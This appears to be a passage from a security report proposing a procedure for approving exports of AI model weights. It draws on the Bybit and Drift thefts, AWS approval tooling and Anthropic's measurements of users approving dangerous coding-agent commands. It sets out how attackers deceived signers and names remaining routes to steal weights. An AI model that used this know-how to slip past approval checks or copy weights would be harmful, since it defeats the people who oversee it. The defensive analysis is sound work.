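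Bybit collected the approvals through Safe{Wallet}, a web application. Each signer read the transaction on Safe's web page and then approved it on a hardware wallet, a device that holds a signing key. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises an interim forensic report by the security company Sygnia, which found that Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, appeared to have compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant a script aimed at Bybit. Safe's own team reported the same finding in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025).

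The altered page was publicly accessible, so outsiders could study the script. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that it behaved normally for everyone else but took these steps when a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet:

1. It saved a copy of the genuine transfer.
2. It replaced the destination, the instruction and the type of operation with the attackers' own.
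3. It sent the altered version to the signer's device.
4. After the signer approved, it put the genuine details back but kept the signature for the altered version.

Because of the last step, the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer on the web page.

The instruction they signed was called "transfer" but moved no money. Bybit's cold wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and it stored the address of the code that set its rules. The instruction made the wallet run the attackers' code, which replaced that address with one of their own. The attackers then controlled the wallet's rules and emptied it. Zhou heard about the loss half an hour after he signed.

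It is less clear what the signers saw on their devices. Zhou, the last to sign, described the signing in a livestream soon afterwards. According to the security company CertiK, he said the details on Safe's page looked correct and he had checked the web address, but he hadn't verified the data on his device. CriptoNoticias reports him saying in the same livestream that the device showed a block of code, which he checked, though not in full detail. The accounts differ on whether he checked the data on the device, but in both he approved a transaction he hadn't understood.

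Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the genuine and altered versions would have looked on two other wallets. Both versions would have appeared mostly as long strings of characters. In the altered version, the operation type had changed from 0 to 1, which allowed the wallet to run outside code. Even this change was not a sure warning, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

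The theft shows that several approvers can authorise an action that all of them have misread. It is not evidence about push fatigue or pretexting, because the public accounts mention no flood of prompts and no caller with a false story, and the executives were expecting a genuine transfer. The attackers may have deceived the Safe developer to get into the developer's computer, but these reports don't establish how they got in. The signers were also on Safe's real website, so a login method that detects fake sites would not have detected a problem.

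Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three signers relied on the same web page. Separate computers may not be enough either. CertiK describes a similar theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which attackers compromised several developers' computers and made each machine show a legitimate transaction.

Careful signers could in theory have caught the change at Bybit. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), they would have needed to compare the transaction's data with the intended action, compare the transaction's fingerprint on the computer with the one on the device, and then repeat the comparison on another computer. This takes several minutes each time, and few people do it.

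Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends making the device's own screen readable. An application's developers supply a file that tells the device how to describe each instruction, so the screen shows, for example, an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 digital dollars instead of a column of digits. The attackers' program would presumably have had no approved description, so Bybit's signers would have seen unreadable data and could have followed a simple rule to refuse it. With this approach, signers depend on whoever writes and reviews the descriptions.

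An automatic rule would have depended less on anyone's attention. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that made only ordinary transfers, or a service that checked every transaction against fixed policies. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends restricting where money can go and delaying large movements. Such a rule has to be part of the wallet, or the wallet has to refuse any transaction that hasn't passed it. The attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, so they would have bypassed a check that was only part of the company's usual routine.

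### Approvals that never expired

Attackers stole about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. Any two members of Drift's five-person Security Council could authorise administrative changes, which took effect immediately. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the blockchain security company BlockSec, reports that the attackers got two members to sign the necessary changes in advance. BlockSec attributes this to phishing or misleading requests, but it wrote two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full investigation. It is therefore uncertain what the members thought they were signing.

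An approval on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The attackers used a feature meant for delayed transactions, which keeps an approval valid until someone with the right authority cancels it. On 27 March, Drift changed a council member, and the signatures the attackers had collected stopped working. By 30 March, they had enough valid signatures again. BlockSec suggests that the changeover may have helped the attackers, because members expect unusual administrative requests at such times.

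The attackers waited until a minute after Drift had made a legitimate test withdrawal. They then submitted the signed changes, took over the administrator's role and loosened the platform's withdrawal limits. They drained the platform in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. With a waiting period, Drift's staff could have seen the change of administrator and blocked it.

Someone who approves a weight export can make the same kind of mistake if the approval stays valid after circumstances change. Each approval should therefore cover one request and expire on a fixed date, and the approver should be able to withdraw it until the copying starts.

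### What approvers see in a current product

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a service called Multi-party approval, which blocks certain sensitive operations until enough members of a team agree. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers follow an emailed link to a web portal that shows details including who made the request, the operation and its time, and the requester's account and region. The portal also lists when each pending request expires.

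These details identify the account and the operation. To judge an export of weights, an approver also needs to know exactly which file is leaving, where it is going and why. A different AWS tool, which gives staff temporary access to sensitive accounts, has a field for the reason. AWS's *Approver Guide* tells approvers to review the reason "if provided". A company should make this field compulsory for exports, although an impostor can fill it in too.

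AWS has put more work into making sure the right people vote. Since February 2026, approvers have had to enter an emailed six-digit code after reviewing a request. AWS (2026) explains that without the code, an administrator of the login system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their name. The code adds little protection if the same administrator can also open the approver's mailbox. AWS also requires the team's approval for changes to its members or to the number of votes needed, so an administrator acting alone can't lower the requirement to one vote.

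AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test request every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond. The test is worthwhile, but approvers can pass it by promptly approving everything. A company could also occasionally send a request that approvers should refuse and record how many approve it, so that it learns this rate before a real attack.

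### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Some of the most relevant data on approving others' requests comes from AI coding agents, which are programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many agents ask permission before running a command that could do harm. The user has to decide whether the command should run, which is closer to judging a colleague's export request than to confirming a login.

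Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%, but only the perfect reviewer rejects the dangerous command. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. That comparison is weak, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

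Anthropic also measured the acceptance rate directly in an experiment. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the acceptance rate was about 86%, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

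The decline is consistent with habituation. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

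The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so reviewers this inattentive add almost nothing to an automatic check.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's instructions. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some code has not agreed to let it overwrite a shared project's history.

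Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the automatic check because they could lead it to a bad decision. An approver's screen should likewise describe the command that the system will run and keep the requester's explanation clearly separate.

The number of prompts also matters. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An export screen shouldn't offer that choice or appear so often that approvers would want it.

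### Two approvers out of ten

A *quorum* is the number of approvals a request needs, such as two from a group of ten eligible people. The protection it gives depends heavily on how many people receive the request.

Suppose each of the AI company's ten approvers has a 5% chance of accepting a false export request, independently of the others. If the request goes to two named approvers and both must accept it, the attacker's chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

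If the request goes to all ten and any two can approve it, the attacker fails only if fewer than two people accept. The probability that nobody accepts is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, and the probability that exactly one person accepts is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 31.5%. That leaves an 8.6% chance that two or more accept, about 34 times the risk with two named approvers. Requiring three acceptances lowers the risk to about 1.2%. Requiring four lowers it to about 0.1%, and four is the minimum needed to do better than two named approvers.

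The software should choose the two approvers. If two of the ten accept 20% of false requests and the other eight accept 1.25%, the average is still 5%. An attacker who can choose the two careless approvers will succeed 4% of the time, compared with 0.19% on average for a random pair. The attacker also must not be able to refile the request until the right pair comes up. Even at 0.25% per request, 20 independent attempts give about a 5% chance of at least one success.

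The 5% may be optimistic. If two named approvers each accepted requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, both would accept about 75% of the time. People who see a few export requests a year should do better than people who see dozens of prompts in a session, but a company would need to run its own tests to know by how much.

The most doubtful assumption is that approvers make mistakes independently. They usually all read the same explanation, so a good story may convince them all. Suppose one false request in ten comes with a pretext that closely fits a real project, and each approver has a 41% chance of accepting it but only a 1% chance of accepting each of the other nine. Each person's overall acceptance rate is still 5% (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01), but their mistakes now tend to happen together. In the extreme case, all approvers accept the same 5% of false requests and reject the rest.

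| Approvals needed | Independent mistakes | One pretext in ten is convincing | Each pretext convinces everybody or nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named approvers | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Three named approvers | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Any two of ten | 8.6% | 10.0% | 5% |
| Any three of ten | 1.2% | 8.5% | 5% |

Requiring a third approval from the group of ten cuts the risk by almost 90% if approvers make mistakes independently, but by only 15% with the shared pretext. If the pretext always fools either everyone or no one, extra approvers make no difference. The theft from Bybit was close to that case, except that the signers saw the same false screen instead of hearing the same false story.

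As with the second check on a credential reset, the approvers should work separately and from different evidence. If one calls the engineer and the other calls the manager responsible for the model, a pretext has to hold up in two conversations with people who know different things.

A large group is more useful for stopping requests than for approving them. If two people approve a false export and the other eight are notified, each with a 10% chance of recognising the problem and stopping the export, there is a 57% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9⁸). A convincing pretext would lower this figure too, but notifying more people can only raise the chance that someone stops the export.

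### A procedure for exporting model weights

The following procedure combines these measures. No published trial has tested the whole of it, and the lengths of time are judgements.

1. **Request.** The engineer selects a file from the company's register of models and a destination from a protected list. She also gives a reason. Adding a destination is a separate privileged action, with its own approvals and delay.
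2. **Named approvers.** The software picks two of the ten at random and excludes the engineer. Nobody else can approve, and she can't ask for different people.
3. **Trusted display.** Each approver reads the request on a computer used only for approvals. It shows the exact file, the destination and who controls it, and any other effect of the command. It takes these details from the command itself.
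4. **Call-backs.** One approver calls the engineer on her recorded number and asks her to state the file, the destination and the reason. The other calls the manager responsible for the model and asks whether any export is due.
5. **Approval.** Each approver uses a security key. The signature covers the exact command, so any later change cancels the approval.
6. **Delay.** The system waits one full working day after the second approval and notifies all ten approvers and the security team. Any of them can stop the export. Both approvals expire a day after the wait ends.
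7. **Refusal by default.** The system refuses the export if an approver doesn't respond, a call goes unanswered, the details disagree or the display can't describe the command.

People can't recognise model weights by looking at them, and anyone can rename a file. The register should therefore store a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The approval computer looks up the hash and shows the approver the model's registered name, even if an intruder has renamed the weights "test data". If the intruder encrypts or splits the file first, its hash won't be in the register and the system will refuse the request.

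The two approval computers should run software that different teams maintain, so that a single compromised developer can't falsify both screens. The storage system that holds the weights must itself check the signatures, destination and waiting period before it releases anything. If only the request website checked them, an attacker could bypass it, as the Bybit thieves would have bypassed a check outside the wallet.

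The delay is safer here than in a credential reset, because a lack of response isn't enough to approve an export. An attacker might still file the request just before a holiday, so the wait is one working day rather than 24 hours.

The procedure is practical only if exports are rare. If each of two approvers spends 30 minutes on an export, twenty exports a year would take 20 hours of their time in total. If the company copies weights to its own data centres every day, people will start approving by habit, so it should let software make those copies, but only to a fixed list of destinations. It should also approve an emergency backup site in advance, so that nobody has to skip the delay when a data centre fails.

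### Fatigue, deception and stolen accounts

This procedure gives an attacker few ways to exploit fatigue. With security keys, there are no push prompts to send to an approver's phone. An attacker who has taken over the engineer's account could file many export requests, but after one refusal the system should block further requests from that account until security staff have spoken to her. A tired approver might still approve the first request without reading it, but the attack would succeed only if the other approver were just as careless and nobody noticed during the delay. The contractor's tap at Uber gave the attacker a login, which under this procedure would only let him submit a request.

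Deception is more likely to work. A caller like those who phoned Twitter's staff can't relay a security key through a fake login page. If the caller instead tells an approver that an export is urgent, the approver still has to check the actual file and destination and speak to the engineer, who knows nothing about it. Tricking the engineer into filing the request herself would work better, because she would then sincerely confirm it. Even then, the manager might know that no export was due, and the protected list of approved destinations would block a copy to the attacker's own computer. But if the attacker already controls a computer at an approved destination, the export could look legitimate to everyone.

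A helpdesk reset like the one reported at MGM might give an attacker one approver's account. Even if the attacker gets past the notices and the waiting period that follow a reset, the software will name that approver only one time in five, and the other approver still has to make a mistake. At a 5% acceptance rate, the attacker's chance rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. If any two of the ten could approve, one stolen account would raise the attacker's chance from 8.6% to 37%, and two stolen accounts would be enough without anyone making a mistake.

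An attacker with administrator rights over the company's login system could take over all ten accounts. The list of approvers' keys should therefore be kept outside that system, and any change to the list should need the same approvals and delay as an export.

Some attacks can still succeed. Two bribed or threatened approvers can pass every check, and only an objection during the delay would stop them. A dishonest engineer with a real project, a plausible reason and an approved destination may deceive two careful people. The staff who maintain the approval computers, the register and the storage system could also change what approvers see or what the system enforces, so no one should be able to alter any of these alone.

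The procedure also covers only official exports of model weights. Engineers who train or run a model may be able to read its weights directly, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts, or finds an administrator's password in a script, could copy the files without asking anyone. The company has to close those routes first, by limiting which accounts and machines can read the weights and blocking large transfers out of its network.
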